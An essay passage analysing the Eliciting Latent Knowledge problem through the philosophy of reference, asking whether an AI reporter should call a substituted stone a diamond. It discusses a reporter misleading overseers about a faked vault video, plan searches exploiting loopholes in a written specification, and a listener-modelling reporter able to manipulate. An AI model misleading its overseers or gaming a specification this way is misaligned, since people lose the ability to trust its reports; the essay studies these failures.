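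A laboratory-grown diamond has the right composition but fills only part of a diamond's role. It works very well in a drill, but it will disappoint someone who bought it as a rare object or a store of value. This is the reverse of Twin Earth, where the liquid fills water's role but has a different composition.

On the referent reading, the stone is a diamond because it is made of C. On the role reading, the answer depends on the list. The stone meets all six clauses we wrote down earlier except the one about a high price. It meets the history clause because C is the material miners have been digging up, although nobody dug up this piece. Five out of six was enough, so it counts as a diamond. If we delete the history clause, it meets four out of five, and the designers have to decide whether four is enough. If they make the price clause compulsory, the stone fails on either list. A buyer who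 cares about origin may want another clause requiring that this particular stone came out of the ground. The referent reading excludes X, but that clause alone would not, because X could be mined too.

Trade rules are decisions about what sellers should say, so they are only indirect evidence of what buyers mean. Still, regulators would have little reason to require "laboratory-grown" before "diamond" unless some buyers would otherwise assume that the stone was mined. Unlike the participants in the experiments, those buyers rely on the word when spending their money.

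### Verdicts on stories and sincere questions

Martí doubts that first reactions to a story show what people really think. She asks her students, "If we called birds 'pigs', would pigs fly?", and about 80% raise their hands for yes. They take the question to be whether the sentence "pigs fly" would be true if people used it in that situation, though they don't believe that renaming birds would make pigs fly. After a short discussion they see the difference. Using Stalnaker's diagonal for a world where "diamond" means glass is the same mistake when the question was about our own word. Someone who calls the Twin Earth liquid "water" may likewise be reporting what its inhabitants call it. Martí would therefore treat first reactions as the start of a conversation in which people can give reasons and change their minds.

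An experiment may also leave it unclear whose knowledge the answer should rely on. In *A New Perspective Concerning Experiments on Semantic Intuitions* (2011), Justin Sytsma and Jonathan Livengood used Kripke's story in which Gödel stole his proof from Schmidt. A character, John, knows Gödel only as the man who proved the theorem. When asked whom John is talking about when he says "Gödel", 42.9% of participants chose the thief. The figure was 31.4% when the question stressed John's point of view, 57.1% when it stressed the narrator's, and 74.3% when it made the narrator's point of view clearer still.

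That story is about a name rather than a substance, but the vault case has the same structure, with the owner in John's position and the predictor in the narrator's. A trainer who asks "Is this what the owner would call a diamond?" might therefore get different labels from one who asks "Given everything we know about this stone, is it a diamond?"

Careful wording and more time for participants to think could deal with some of this. Verdicts gathered that way would be good evidence of how people apply a word once they know the facts. Designers could use them to learn which clauses people treat as compulsory and which stones their users disagree about.

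The participants in these experiments already know what the liquid is made of and what it does, and only have to decide what to call it. The owner of the vault, who is asking a sincere question, will get the label from the reporter and has to work out the facts from it. To find out whether "yes" would mislead such a person, an experimenter would have to withhold the story, pass on only the reporter's answer, and ask the person what the stone is made of, whether it will scratch steel, whether it came from a mine and how much a jeweller would pay for it.

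## Choosing a reading: the referent, the role, or what the listener learns

In this invented example, three people ask the reporter, "Is there a diamond in the vault?" A guard asks because someone may have swapped the stone. A toolmaker needs something that will cut steel. A buyer only wants to own a diamond. A thief has replaced the original stone, made of C, with one made of X, and the predictor's world model includes both the theft and the properties of X.

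Before asking, each of the three assigns a probability of 0.90 to the original still being there, 0.09 to a glass fake, and 0.01 to some other material that does a diamond's job. They will hear only "yes" or "no". Whether the reporter uses the referent reading or the role reading, one of them ends up with less accurate beliefs about the vault than before.

### Following the stuff

On the referent reading, the reporter answers no, because the stone isn't C. The guard now knows that something is wrong. The buyer keeps the money, and a seller who followed the US trade guides would also have refused to call this stone a diamond.

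People who use a word for a kind of stuff usually want to keep track of the stuff itself, including properties that nobody has discovered yet. Suppose X goes cloudy after twenty years. The buyer who heard "no" has avoided a bad purchase, although nobody had thought to ask about cloudiness. A written list would not have protected that buyer, because it covers only the failures its writers foresaw.

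The referent reading also resists a kind of tampering. An AI gains nothing by putting X in every ring and drill, because that doesn't turn X into diamond.

An older argument about AI and ethics is similar. If "right" meant "whatever people want", an AI could make any act right by changing what people want. The philosopher Richard Chappell interpreted Yudkowsky's theory of ethics as a way to block this. On his interpretation, human desires determine what "right" refers to, much as clarity and hardness determine what "diamond" refers to on Kripke's view. The word refers to the things people actually care about, such as love and friendship, rather than to the desires themselves. It still refers to those things when we talk about a world whose inhabitants care about something else, so murder would still be wrong if everyone had the desires of a serial killer. Those people could truly say "murder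 is right" in their own language, but they would be using "right" to refer to something else.

In *By Which It May Be Judged*, Yudkowsky (2012) declined to call this rigid designation. He pointed out that someone who hears the word "numbers" and thinks of Euclidean geometry isn't making a false claim, but has only attached the sound to a different subject. This is true but compatible with rigidity, which concerns a word as its present speakers use it, whatever others use the same sound to mean. Chappell explained that he wanted only to show how desires could fix the reference without becoming part of it. Yudkowsky answered that this sounded good to him, though he would have preferred to put it without the notion of reference.

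Chappell did not accept the theory. He objected that it makes people with different basic values talk past each other when they seem to disagree about what is right. The objection matters much less for "diamond", because a jeweller and a drilling company that disagree about X can agree that they use the word differently and get on with their work.

He also objected that the theory only moves the relativity to an earlier stage, where desires fix the reference. This objection does carry over to the vault. The referent reading protects people only from changes that come after the word's reference is fixed. If forgers had been mixing X into the trade for centuries, the stuff we call "diamond" might already include X, and a reporter that followed the referent would then accept their stones.

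An AI could also exploit the referent reading by grinding the diamond to dust, which is still C. If dust is easier to guard than a stone, a search for plans that keep "diamond" in the vault may find this one.

The toolmaker's more immediate complaint is that the answer "no," though true, leaves them much more wrong about whether the stone will cut steel. The stone would cut well, and before asking, the toolmaker gave that a probability of 0.91, the sum for the original and for a working substitute. The answer rules out the original and leaves glass at 0.09 and a substitute at 0.01, so the probability that the stone will cut falls to 0.01/0.10, or 0.10.

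A defender of the referent reading can reply that the toolmaker should have asked "Will the stone cut steel?", because the answer doesn't depend on what "diamond" means. This is good advice for a toolmaker who already suspects that the material and its uses might not always go together. But every diamond this toolmaker has handled was good for cutting, so "Is it a diamond?" has always been a good way to ask whether a stone will cut.

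### Following the role

On the history-free role reading, the reporter answers yes. The toolmaker is now certain that the stone will cut, and is right.

The guard does badly. They began with a probability of 0.10 that the original stone was gone. The answer "yes" rules out glass but not a substitute, so that probability falls to 0.01/0.91, or about 0.011. The guard becomes nearly certain that nobody has swapped the stone, even if they know which reading the reporter uses. A guard who takes the answer on the referent reading will have no suspicion left.

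The buyer's case is less clear. Under the diamond role we wrote down, people who know what the material is are happy to pay a high price for it. But a buyer who has heard only "yes" doesn't know what the material is, so the answer relies on the approval of customers who know something this buyer doesn't.

Two arguments from philosophy seem to support the role. Chalmers holds that the primary content of a thought governs its rational relations to other thoughts. In his example, Oscar on Earth and his duplicate on Twin Earth both think "water is wet". Their thoughts concern different liquids, so the secondary intensions differ, but the primary intensions are the same. If both men are thirsty, both will reach for the glass, and their shared primary intension explains this better than the chemistry, which neither of them knows. Similarly, the toolmaker's plans depend on what the stone can do.

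Jackson (2004), in *Why We Need A-Intensions*, argues that the primary intension, which he calls the A-intension, is also what speakers pass on to one another. We inform people by narrowing down the possibilities, as when we point to a time in a railway timetable or circle a place on a treasure map. In his example, ships once flew a yellow flag to warn of yellow fever, which worked because sailors and harbourmasters both knew what the flag stood for. Tree rings, by contrast, carry information about a tree's age only to people who know some botany. Jackson thinks words work like flags, because speakers who didn't know which properties went with which words could hardly use them to arrange to be in the same room at the same time.

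Jackson then uses a sentence's A-intension to represent its information, because the set of possible worlds where the sentence is true in the ordinary sense doesn't always represent it. "There are electrons" and "Actually, there are electrons" make the same claim about the world. But because our world has electrons, the sentence with "actually" is true at every world, even those without any. The two sentences have the same A-intension, which rules out just the worlds without electrons.

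Jackson applies this to "There is water" and "There is H2O", which have the same secondary intension. Before Lavoisier, people told each other where to find water, but it would be odd to say they were telling each other where to find H2O. Jackson concludes that they passed on the A-intension, roughly that there was some of the stuff that fills the lakes and falls from the sky.

*A-intensions and communication* (2004), a reply to Jackson, casts doubt on the last step. Even if such properties fix what a word refers to, it is much harder to show that people also communicate them. A harbourmaster who sees the yellow flag learns about the fever, not about the agreement that gave the flag its meaning.

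But even if Jackson is right, his argument does not support answering yes about the stone of X. He holds that the property people associate with "water" is partly *egocentric*: it involves a relation to the speakers. Water is the watery kind *of our acquaintance*. XYZ on a distant planet lacks that property, even if it quenches thirst there. By the same reasoning, diamond is the hard, clear kind we have been dealing with, and the thief's stone is of some other kind. Jackson's argument therefore supports the history-laden role, which gives the same answer here as the referent reading.

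He leaves some room for a looser use. He thinks ordinary speakers had never decided whether H2O counts as water in any form, or only when it has enough of water's familiar properties. He also thinks Putnam's work pushed philosophers towards the view that the form doesn't matter. People could instead have treated water and H2O as they treat diamond and carbon. Graphite is carbon too, but nobody calls it diamond, so people already care about form as well as composition when they use that word. This helps explain why a heap of dust seems a poor answer to a request for a diamond, but it gives no reason to accept a stone with no carbon in it as a diamond.

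The case for the history-free role therefore has to rest on its usefulness, and the toolmaker is a good example of that. But an AI searching for high-scoring plans will find the easiest way to satisfy the list, which is how the plan in the earlier example scored 0.98 on this reading and only 0.90 on the referent reading. Its substitutes also won't be a representative sample of the materials that pass. An AI that picks whatever is easiest to obtain or guard will favour materials that save effort by lacking properties nobody listed, such as staying clear for twenty years.

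Designers can reply by adding requirements, such as that the stone stay clear for a century, and then that it survive heat, acid and a drop onto concrete. Each new clause rules out some bad substitutes. If a material passed every test that anyone would ever care about, perhaps only the guard would still have a complaint. But the designers have to think of each clause before the search finds the gap, and if they add the history clause to avoid this work, they are following C again.

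### What a bare "yes" conveys

Under both readings, the reporter settles what the answer means and leaves the listener to interpret it. A reporter could instead consider what each answer would lead the listener to believe, and choose the one that leaves them with the truth about what they need to know. This requires an account of what people learn from an utterance when they are not sure what its words stand for, which Stalnaker gave in his 1978 paper "Assertion".

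In that paper, the people in a conversation share a *context set*, which contains the possible worlds that they treat as live options. An assertion is a proposal to remove from the set every world where the asserted proposition is false. Sider, in *Stalnaker on Assertion*, a teaching handout, lists three principles that Stalnaker thinks assertions should satisfy:

1. The proposition is true in some worlds of the context set but not in all of them.
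2. In every world of the set, the utterance expresses a proposition, and that proposition has a truth value there.
3. The utterance expresses the same proposition in every world of the set.

If an assertion would break a principle on its ordinary meaning, listeners look for another interpretation, often the diagonal proposition. Sider's example is someone who hears a voice in the next room and says, "That is either Zsa Zsa Gabor or Elizabeth Anscombe." On Kripke's view of names and Kaplan's view of "that", the sentence expresses a necessary truth if the speaker in the next room is one of those two women and a necessary falsehood if it is anyone else. Neither would be worth asserting. The diagonal proposition is true in the worlds where one of the two is in the room and false where someone else is, which is the information the listener wanted.

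Now take a listener who knows that the vault stone is C, perhaps from a laboratory report, but doesn't know whether the stones in mines and rings are C, as in world A, or X, as in world B. The reporter says, "The stone in the vault is a diamond." If the usual stones are C, "diamond" refers to C, and the sentence is true whichever world we evaluate it in. If they are X, it is false in both:

| | Evaluated at A | Evaluated at B |
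|---|---|---|
| **Words as people use them in A** | true | true |
| **Words as people use them in B** | false | false |

Stalnaker draws the same pattern for "Hesperus is Phosphorus" in *Assertion Revisited*. Neither row helps the listener, because neither distinguishes A from B. The diagonal is true at A and false at B, so the listener concludes that the world is like A. The listener has therefore learned something about everybody else's rings from a report about the vault.

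More often the listener will be unsure about the vault as well. That gives four possibilities, and the diagonal entries are in bold:

| | A, with C in the vault | A, with X in the vault | B, with C in the vault | B, with X in the vault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A, with C in the vault** | **true** | false | true | false |
| **A, with X in the vault** | true | **false** | true | false |
| **B, with C in the vault** | false | true | **false** | true |
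| **B, with X in the vault** | false | true | false | **true** |

The sentence expresses one proposition in the upper two rows and another in the lower two, which breaks the principle that it should express the same one in every row. On the diagonal, "yes" leaves two possibilities, A with C in the vault and B with X in the vault. So the listener learns that the vault stone is the same stuff as the usual stones, but not what that stuff is. A listener who already knows that the world is like A can drop the last two columns, and then learns from "yes" that the stone is C.

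"Yes" and "no" are both informative to the guard, who wants to know whether the stone is unusual. Neither answer helps the toolmaker, because both materials cut steel and the stone will therefore do in all four possibilities.

If the reporter answers according to the history-free role, the same sentence is true in all four possibilities, which breaks the principle that an assertion should be false in at least one live possibility. When an answer would be pointless on one interpretation, people tend to find another that gives it a point. A guard who is wondering only whether the stone is C or X will therefore probably take "yes" to mean that nobody has swapped it. This makes the role reading most misleading when the guard already suspects a swap.

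A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2011) includes another of Stalnaker's examples, in which Smith says "You are a fool" and the utterance expresses different propositions in different live possibilities. Its diagonal proposition is roughly that whatever Smith said is true. A bare "yes" from the reporter is very similar, because the listener learns from it that the answer to their question is yes, whatever exactly the question was.

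Stalnaker presents all this as a repair for special cases, since speakers normally presume that their listeners understand them, and so convey the ordinary proposition. He describes a policeman who objects that a driver's licence requires corrective lenses but the driver isn't wearing glasses. The driver says, "I've got contacts," and the policeman replies that he doesn't care who the driver knows. Such a misunderstanding soon comes to light. Schwarz, in *Stalnaker on Reinterpreting Assertions*, takes the rule to be that an utterance conveys the diagonal if and only if the context leaves it unclear which proposition the words express. By that rule, a reporter may usually be in the special case, because few owners of diamonds could say what would make some new material count as a diamond. They may also never find out that they misunderstood the reporter's answer.

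For Jackson, such sentences always convey their A-intensions, with no special circumstances required. He once took A-intensions to be essentially Stalnaker's diagonal propositions, but he later became unsure, and he accepts that Stalnaker would not agree with his use of them. A-intensions and diagonal propositions give the same result in the table with four possibilities, where the A-intension of "the stone in the vault is a diamond" is also true only if the vault stone matches the usual ones.

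Bochner argues that the account predicts the wrong truth value for some assertions that refer to particular things, and traces the fault partly to a theory of context that gives reality too small a role in determining what words refer to. A simple version of the problem arises when the context set leaves out the real situation. Suppose the buyer has never imagined that anything but a diamond could do a diamond's job, and so considers only two possibilities, the original stone and a glass fake. If the reporter answers yes, the buyer concludes that the original is there, and if it answers no, the buyer concludes that the stone is glass. Both conclusions are false, so a reporter that may say only "yes" or "no" can't lead this buyer to the truth.

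When the listener has the right possibility in mind, the policy achieves its aim. The guard hears no, the toolmaker hears yes, and both are right about what they wanted to know. But they have asked the same question about the same stone, and when they compare answers they will conclude that the reporter is broken or lying. A reporter that chooses its words by their effect on beliefs also needs a detailed model of each listener, which it could equally use to manipulate them. And anyone who can change what the listener believes, or what the reporter thinks the listener wants, can change the answer.

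Like the human simulator, the reporter described here depends on a model of a person's beliefs. But it takes the facts from the predictor, not just from the video, and uses its model of the listener only to choose words. Even so, it might be hard to train for one without getting the other. It seems safer to fix the meaning of the answer first and then use the listener's beliefs to test it. If the listener would draw a false conclusion from the answer, the reporter should say more.

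### Stating both facts

Saying more is the obvious remedy. The reporter could tell all three people:

> The stone in the vault is not the original. It contains no carbon, so it is not the material people have been calling diamond. It is as hard and clear as a diamond and cuts the same things.

The guard, the toolmaker and the buyer can each find what they need in this without knowing which reading of "diamond" the reporter prefers. The toolmaker's probability that the stone cuts steel rises from 0.91 to 1, and the guard's probability of a swap rises from 0.10 to 1. The buyer had given some other material of this sort a probability of only 0.01 and now knows that the vault contains one.

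The sentence about the original is worth including even though the question was about a kind of stuff. If the thief had left another stone of C, the answer would have been yes on both the referent and role readings, and the guard, hearing only that, would have missed the theft.

Chalmers's pluralism about meaning favours this policy. He sees no need to decide whether the primary or the secondary intension is *the* content of an utterance, since each can serve some of the purposes content is meant to serve. He also denies that this makes "water" ambiguous. He thinks the word has both intensions wherever it occurs, and the surrounding phrase determines which one matters. "It is necessary that water is H2O" depends on the secondary intension, while "It is knowable a priori that water is H2O" depends on the primary one. "Is there a diamond in the vault?" contains no phrase of that kind, so the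 reporter has to make the distinction in its answer. It has to report what the stone consists of and what the stone can do, because the two intensions agree about any stone that is in the vault now and reporting them separately would not be enough.

*ELK Thought Dump*, a collection of notes on ARC's problem, compares "left," which depends on which way the speaker is facing, with "west," which is easy to communicate from one person to another. The notes describe the reporter's job as translating from the predictor's private perspective into language like "west." "Contains no carbon" and "scratches steel" are closer to "west" than "diamond" is. They are not perfectly clear, since a stone may scratch one kind of steel and not another, but a guard and a toolmaker are much less likely to understand them differently.

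The sample answer uses about forty words where one was enough, and the owner of a large vault may ask about thousands of stones. People who receive the same careful paragraph every day stop reading it. So the reporter should give the short answer when the stone is the original, in its usual condition, and save the longer one for cases where the stone is made of the right stuff or does the right job, but not both.

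A search procedure needs numbers rather than a paragraph. The designers can give it one number for each reading, but they then have to decide how to combine them. A cautious rule is to accept a plan only if both numbers are high enough. This excludes the plan that substitutes X, and also the plan that grinds the diamond to dust, because dust has lost most of what the role requires.

Deciding which differences are worth mentioning is much harder. The stone in the vault always differs from the one that was there yesterday. It is a day older, has lost or gained a few atoms, and may sit a millimetre further to the left. No reporter could list every difference, and a list long enough to seem complete would bury the theft among trivial changes. The reporter could mention whatever makes the role and referent readings disagree. That covers X, but not the second stone of C or a slight yellow tint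 that ruins the price. The reporter could also mention any fact that would change what the listener does next. That covers far more, but the reporter would again need a detailed model of each listener and could again mislead by leaving things out.

Search makes the omissions worse, because if the designers fix a list of differences that the reporter must mention, the plans that score best may be those whose side effects are not on it. Asking further questions helps, but listeners have to suspect something first. The best protection is probably to have the reporter mention any swap before describing how the new stone compares. A guard who knows that someone has replaced the stone will think of the other questions without help.

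| Policy | Is the answer true? | Use to the three askers | Resistance to tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referent reading: "no" | yes, about the stuff | good for the guard, bad for the toolmaker, and the buyer may suspect glass | good once the reference is fixed, but it accepts dust |
| History-free role reading: "yes" | yes, about the job | good for the toolmaker, bad for the guard, and the buyer doesn't learn what the stone is | poor, because any substitute that satisfies the list will pass |
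| Whatever leaves the listener with the truth: "no" to the guard, "yes" to the toolmaker | each answer is true on one reading | good for the guard and the toolmaker, but fails a buyer who has never imagined a substitute | poor, because the answer depends on a model of the listener |
| Both facts | yes, on either reading | good for all three if they read it | good if both facts must be acceptable, but open to changes the reporter leaves out |

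When the referent and role readings give different answers, the reporter should give both to anyone who can read a sentence. If there is room for only one word or number, the referent reading is the better default because its mistakes are easier to catch. A toolmaker who is wrongly told no under the referent reading loses a usable stone but can still ask whether it cuts, while a guard who is wrongly told yes under the role reading has no reason to ask anything else.

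## Avoiding the choice by asking only unambiguous questions

Designers would not need a default reading if they could ask only questions on which the referent and role readings agree. Christiano and colleagues restrict their own problem in roughly this way and call the restricted version *narrow elicitation*. The AI has to answer only questions that already mean something to the person asking, and only where the right answer would be unambiguous to someone who understood what was happening. It doesn't have to explain new concepts or resolve unclear definitions. If something beyond human understanding is going on, it is allowed to attribute the result to chance.

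Asking only unambiguous questions is partly a research method, since the easier problem is a sensible place to start. But Christiano and colleagues also think there is a good chance that this narrow version is enough to deploy powerful AI safely. The AI would keep people safe and let their future selves answer the hard questions about what they want. Someone comparing two plans would need only mundane facts, such as which plan leaves them without a meal tomorrow.

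### What counts as a failure

A reporter fails ARC's test if it gives an answer that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than some other answer. If a thief has emptied the vault and faked the video, and the predictor has worked this out, a reporter that says "Yes, there is a diamond" fails, because "yes" is worse than "no" on both readings. If the thief has instead left a stone of X, "yes" is worse than "no" on the referent reading but better on the role reading. Neither answer is unambiguously worse, so a reporter can follow either reading and pass.

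A training rule that Christiano and colleagues suggest for coping with human mistakes has the same effect. To score an answer A, the trainers generate an alternative A′ and compare the two:

loss(A) = 1 if A is unambiguously worse than A′, and 0 otherwise

Trainers who followed this rule would penalize neither "yes" nor "no" as an answer about the stone of X, so the reporter's answer would depend on whatever the training procedure happens to favour.

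The word "knows" is in quotation marks because Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge, and they leave the final verdict to human judgement. They do list signs that together make a strong case, though they don't insist on every one. The most important sign here is that the question is unambiguously about something "out there" in the real world, which they call Z. This has to hold both in the case at hand and in all the relevant training examples. Several other signs also bear on what the question refers to:

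- The two answers differ by a lot compared with any vagueness in the definition of Z.
- Z has observable effects, and people roughly understand them.
- The AI can predict what people would say about the relevant concepts, even in hypothetical cases.
- Some feature of the AI's computation reliably goes along with Z, and the AI does better in training because of this.

An empty pedestal behind a faked video can show all of these signs. The case with X in the vault lacks the first one, because Z could be either the carbon lattice or whatever fills the role of a diamond. The two occurred together in every training example, so any feature of the computation that tracked one also tracked the other.

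The sign about effects makes Z sound like a role, but it requires only that people know roughly what Z does. They may not know what Z is, just as people in 1750 knew what water did without knowing its chemistry.

### Can people say which question they meant?

A reader of the Alignment Research Center's prize announcement imagined two worlds whose inhabitants ask, "Is there a diamond in the room?" In one world they mean "Is there actually a diamond?", and in the other they mean "Do I believe there is a diamond?" Neither population can set up a situation where the two answers differ, so they produce identical training sets. The reader asked whether a reporter has to answer differently in the two worlds.

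The reply was that it should, because people can describe situations in which the answers differ even if they can't create them, and trainers could check the reporter's answers against those descriptions. But if people can't say which of two interpretations they meant, any failure is ambiguous and doesn't count against the method.

By that standard, X is outside the problem for now. Trainers can describe the stone to people, but the Twin Earth experiments suggest that people will not settle on one reading. One owner can still bring the case back in by asking, "Does the stone on the pedestal contain carbon?" This question has one Z, and a reporter that knows the answer but gets it wrong has failed.

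Another reader objected that predicting what people say is not the same as understanding them. Someone who is told that the camera is hacked and the diamond is in the robber's pocket will say that the diamond isn't in the room. An AI could predict this answer just by assuming that the person believes what they were told. According to this reader, understanding a question means having a place in one's own model for the answer, and a giant low-level model may have no such place for "Where is the diamond?" This is a good objection to relying on predicted speech alone. The last sign on the list partly answers it, because that sign concerns how the AI's own computation relates to Z.

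A third reader doubted that clarification could ever be enough. The AI might learn "Shmafe", meaning safe from every attack that people can understand or detect, in place of "safe". The reader argued that no theory of meaning rules this out:

- If words have definitions, people can't spell them out completely.
- If people name a sample first and discover its nature later, a cleverer AI will arrive at a better and different definition.
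- If a word means what its speaker intends, the speaker may intend whatever an ideally informed version of themselves would mean, and the AI will work that out using its own concepts.

The second step is doubtful. On Putnam's view, a modern chemist knows far more about gold than Archimedes did but is still talking about the same metal. The reader also explained in one line how "Shmafe" differs from "safe", so people can communicate the difference, although getting a reporter to respect it is a separate problem.

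### Miasma and the machine in Bob's brain

Christiano and colleagues think research should mostly ignore cases where the correct answer is unclear, but they discuss a few to explain what they want. In one, an AI knows that viruses cause flu, while the people it works for blame miasma. Ten guests fall ill after a party, and miasma is the only explanation these people have for such an outbreak. If they ask whether miasma was present, Christiano and colleagues would like the AI to say yes. But if a bioterrorist found the guest list and poisoned everyone on it, the AI should not blame miasma, even though people might.

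| What "miasma" applies to | Flu spreads at the party | Someone poisons the guests |
|---|---|---|
| Anything that leaves the same visible pattern of illness (an appearance role) | yes | yes |
| Whatever normally produces that pattern, acting in its normal way (a causal role) | yes | no |
| Whatever has in fact been causing such outbreaks (one referent reading) | yes | no |
| Bad air and nothing else (another referent reading) | no | no |
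| Whatever people would blame on miasma (the human simulator) | yes | yes |

The desired answers, yes and then no, match the second and third rows. An appearance role can't produce them because both parties look the same to the people who ask, so the role has to include facts about how the illness comes about. For example, a miasma should also threaten a waiter who breathed the same air, whereas the poisoner spares anyone not on the list.

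Nothing plays most of the role phlogiston was supposed to play, but viruses play enough of miasma's role that answering "yes" when people ask whether miasma is present would be useful, though it may also confirm their belief in bad air. Christiano and colleagues would never accept a case about miasma as a clear failure of a reporter, because miasma theory is not detailed enough to give questions about miasma an unambiguous meaning.

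Their example of Bob's brain comes closer to the referent reading. Alice asks Bob to pick a random number from 1 to 10, and he says 7. She doesn't know that tiny machines have nudged the electrical field in one of his neurons. An AI may still attribute the 7 to randomness, because Alice had no particular cause in mind and the machines are no more mysterious to her than the ordinary chemistry of neurons.

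Alice then asks for the capital of France, and Bob says "Paris". This time, someone has replaced the part of his brain that recalls facts with a machine that works out the answer. Christiano and colleagues hold that it would be unambiguously wrong to say that Bob said this because he learned it in school.

On a role reading, whatever stores facts and produces them on request counts as memory, so the machine qualifies. On a referent reading, "memory" refers to the mechanism people's brains have used all along, and the machine does not qualify. Alice's explanation depends on that mechanism even if nobody knows how it works. A role defined partly by history would also exclude the machine.

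### Asking why the stone looks the same

The example of a replaced chair shows how to get a useful answer without settling what an ambiguous word means. Someone asks an AI that models only constantly changing fields whether this is the chair they were sitting on a minute ago. The AI should still say yes if nobody has replaced the chair, because the fact that it is the same chair explains why it looks the same at 7:06 as it did at 7:05. If someone has swapped in a lookalike, it would be wrong to explain the resemblance by saying that nothing has happened to the chair.

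That explanation would be just as wrong if somebody had replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time, although it would be less clear whether it was still the same chair. The role and referent readings don't help in either version, because there is a chair in the room on both readings and the question is about one particular chair.

Christiano and colleagues apply this approach to people as well. Suppose a video shows people who appear safe. The normal story is that they are safe and that a working camera recorded them. Alternatively, the camera may be pointing at a film, or the people may be automata or actors trained to look happy. In each of these alternatives, the scene looks normal only because somebody worked to make it look that way. The reporter has to distinguish the normal story from the alternatives, but it needn't describe what actually happened and may even attribute it to chance.

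In the case of the stone of X, the owner would ask, "Why does the stone on the pedestal look like yesterday's stone?" Normally the answer is that it is yesterday's stone, and stones hardly change overnight. That answer is false here, because somebody chose a new stone to look like the old one. A reporter can say so without deciding whether X is diamond. The same answer would reveal a swap for another stone of C.

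The owner can also ask about the stone's earlier history. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with a strawberry that an AI has made from scratch. On a role reading, it is a strawberry if it tastes and behaves like one. On a referent reading, the answer depends on what makes something the same kind of fruit, which might be its structure or its descent. They don't require a reporter to decide. Instead, the person can ask where the object came from:

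1. Did somebody pick it from a strawberry plant?
2. Did that plant grow from a seed?
3. Did the seed come from another strawberry plant?
4. Does the line lead back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything strange?

If the AI made a plant with the right DNA, the chain breaks at the second question. The chain for the owner's diamond would run back from the pedestal to the jeweller who cut the stone and the miner who dug it up. A laboratory-grown diamond has no miner in its history, but a person can understand how it was made and decide whether that matters.

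Asking only unambiguous questions works best when the AI or a thief has interfered. Suppose that miners have always found a little X alongside C, and that an honest dealer offers a stone of X for sale. The stone's history is ordinary and began long before there was any AI, but the buyer still has to decide whether X counts as diamond. Similarly, the Chinese carvers who first saw jadeite knew where it came from but still had to decide whether it was jade.

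People can also want an outcome that has an unusual history. The Alignment Research Center later based a test called mechanistic anomaly detection on this question, and a reader called Vaniver objected that important tasks usually involve getting something done for unusual reasons. Keeping a diamond where it is preserves an existing situation, but a safe cure for cancer would be new, and a test for abnormal causes might flag it because it worked.

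*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* reports experiments on the basic technique, using detectors that draw on a model's internal features to flag inputs that differ substantially from the training environment. On some tasks, the detectors distinguish anomalous inputs from normal ones very well. But an anomaly may be harmless, as when a diamond has an unusual recent history because a jeweller took it out to clean.

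### Has something already gone wrong?

The argument that narrow questions are enough depends on Christiano and colleagues' claim that once it is ambiguous whether people are alive, healthy or happy, something has already gone wrong. If so, the AI should avoid ambiguous cases anyway, and nobody needs correct answers in them.

Some ambiguity seems harmless. Suppose jewellers openly sell X and customers come to prefer it. After a few decades, it may be unclear whether most people's rings contain diamonds, but nobody is worse off. The claim was about people rather than stones, so a medical case is a better test. Suppose a patient who has lost much of her memory chooses an implant that stores facts and retrieves them for her, like the machine in Bob's brain. The operation is a success, even though it is debatable whether she "remembers" the capital of France, and perhaps also whether she is healthy.

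Defenders of the claim can reply that the patient agreed to the implant and that her doctors can explain what it does. "Did anyone do this to her without her knowledge?" has a clear answer, which distinguishes her from Bob. This is a good reply, but anyone who makes it concedes that ambiguity about a person's health doesn't always mean that something has gone wrong. It is better to treat such ambiguity as a reason to stop and investigate. Christiano and colleagues accept a future in which AI systems mostly wait for people to work out what is good, but waiting would harm some people, including a patient who needs the implant this year.

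Harm can also occur when every answer is clear. Another reader of the Alignment Research Center's prize announcement asked about an owner who loses the diamond in a divorce settlement. The diamond can still be in the vault on both readings, with nothing wrong with the cameras, but belong to someone else.

Christiano and colleagues themselves describe a more worrying example. A person watches a ten-second advertisement that a brilliant marketer has chosen to produce as many paperclips as possible. Five years later, the person decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes their time to making them. Throughout, they are alive, well fed and apparently happy. Narrow questions can reveal that people who look safe on camera are dead, but not that a clever plan has slowly changed what they want.

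Christiano and colleagues tentatively suggest comparing the person with versions of themselves who saw other advertisements. Nearly all of those versions would think the paperclips were a bad outcome, so the opinion of the one who disagrees should carry little weight. But the majority can also be wrong. If most mixtures of gases would slowly drive people mad, and the AI considers many possible atmospheres, then the sane people breathing ordinary air will be the exception. Christiano and colleagues therefore want the AI to favour conditions similar to the ones people are adapted to. Deciding which new conditions are similar enough is harder than deciding whether there is a diamond in the vault.

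### Allowing the answer "ambiguous"

Even designers who want only narrow questions need the reporter to do something when a case turns out to be unclear. One response to ARC's report argues that there is a dilemma here. It supposes a method that learns from easy cases, which people can label correctly, and makes two guarantees. The resulting reporter never says yes when the true answer is no, and it says yes to at least one case beyond the easy ones. The trainers can then repeat the process:

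1. Train a reporter on the easy cases.
2. Add the new cases to which it says yes. These labels are correct, because the reporter never says yes wrongly.
3. Train another reporter on the enlarged set, and continue.

If it is always possible to find a predictor that has worked out enough for the next step, the process can end only when it has covered every case. The argument doesn't prove that this ever happens. But a reporter that covered every case would have answers for all the strange ones, including those where people would have to decide how to extend their concepts. That decision depends on what people value, and the training labels contained only plain facts, such as whether a diamond was in a vault. So it is hard to see where the reporter could have got those answers.

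The main reply is that there need not be a true answer for every case. A reporter can recognize the easy cases, solve some hard but unambiguous ones, and answer "ambiguous" to the rest. If a plan would take the diamond apart and reassemble it molecule by molecule, the reporter can leave the question open, and the AI can look for a plan that gets a clear yes. Similarly, an AI could make sure that nobody is burning in a volcano without first deciding, for every possible arrangement of molecules, whether it is a person.

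A reporter that knew both readings could answer "ambiguous" whenever they disagree:

| Outcome of a plan | Role reading | Referent reading | Reporter's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original stone stays | yes | yes | yes |
| X replaces it | yes | no | ambiguous |
| The stone is ground to dust | no | yes | ambiguous |
| Theft behind a faked video | no | no | no |

The earlier plan with three outcomes would get "yes" with probability 0.90, "ambiguous" with 0.08 and "no" with 0.02. An AI that looks for a clear yes would prefer the second plan, which scores 0.93. The designers can therefore often avoid picking a reading when the task is to choose plans. But an owner who already has X in the vault would learn less from "ambiguous" than from the two-part answer.

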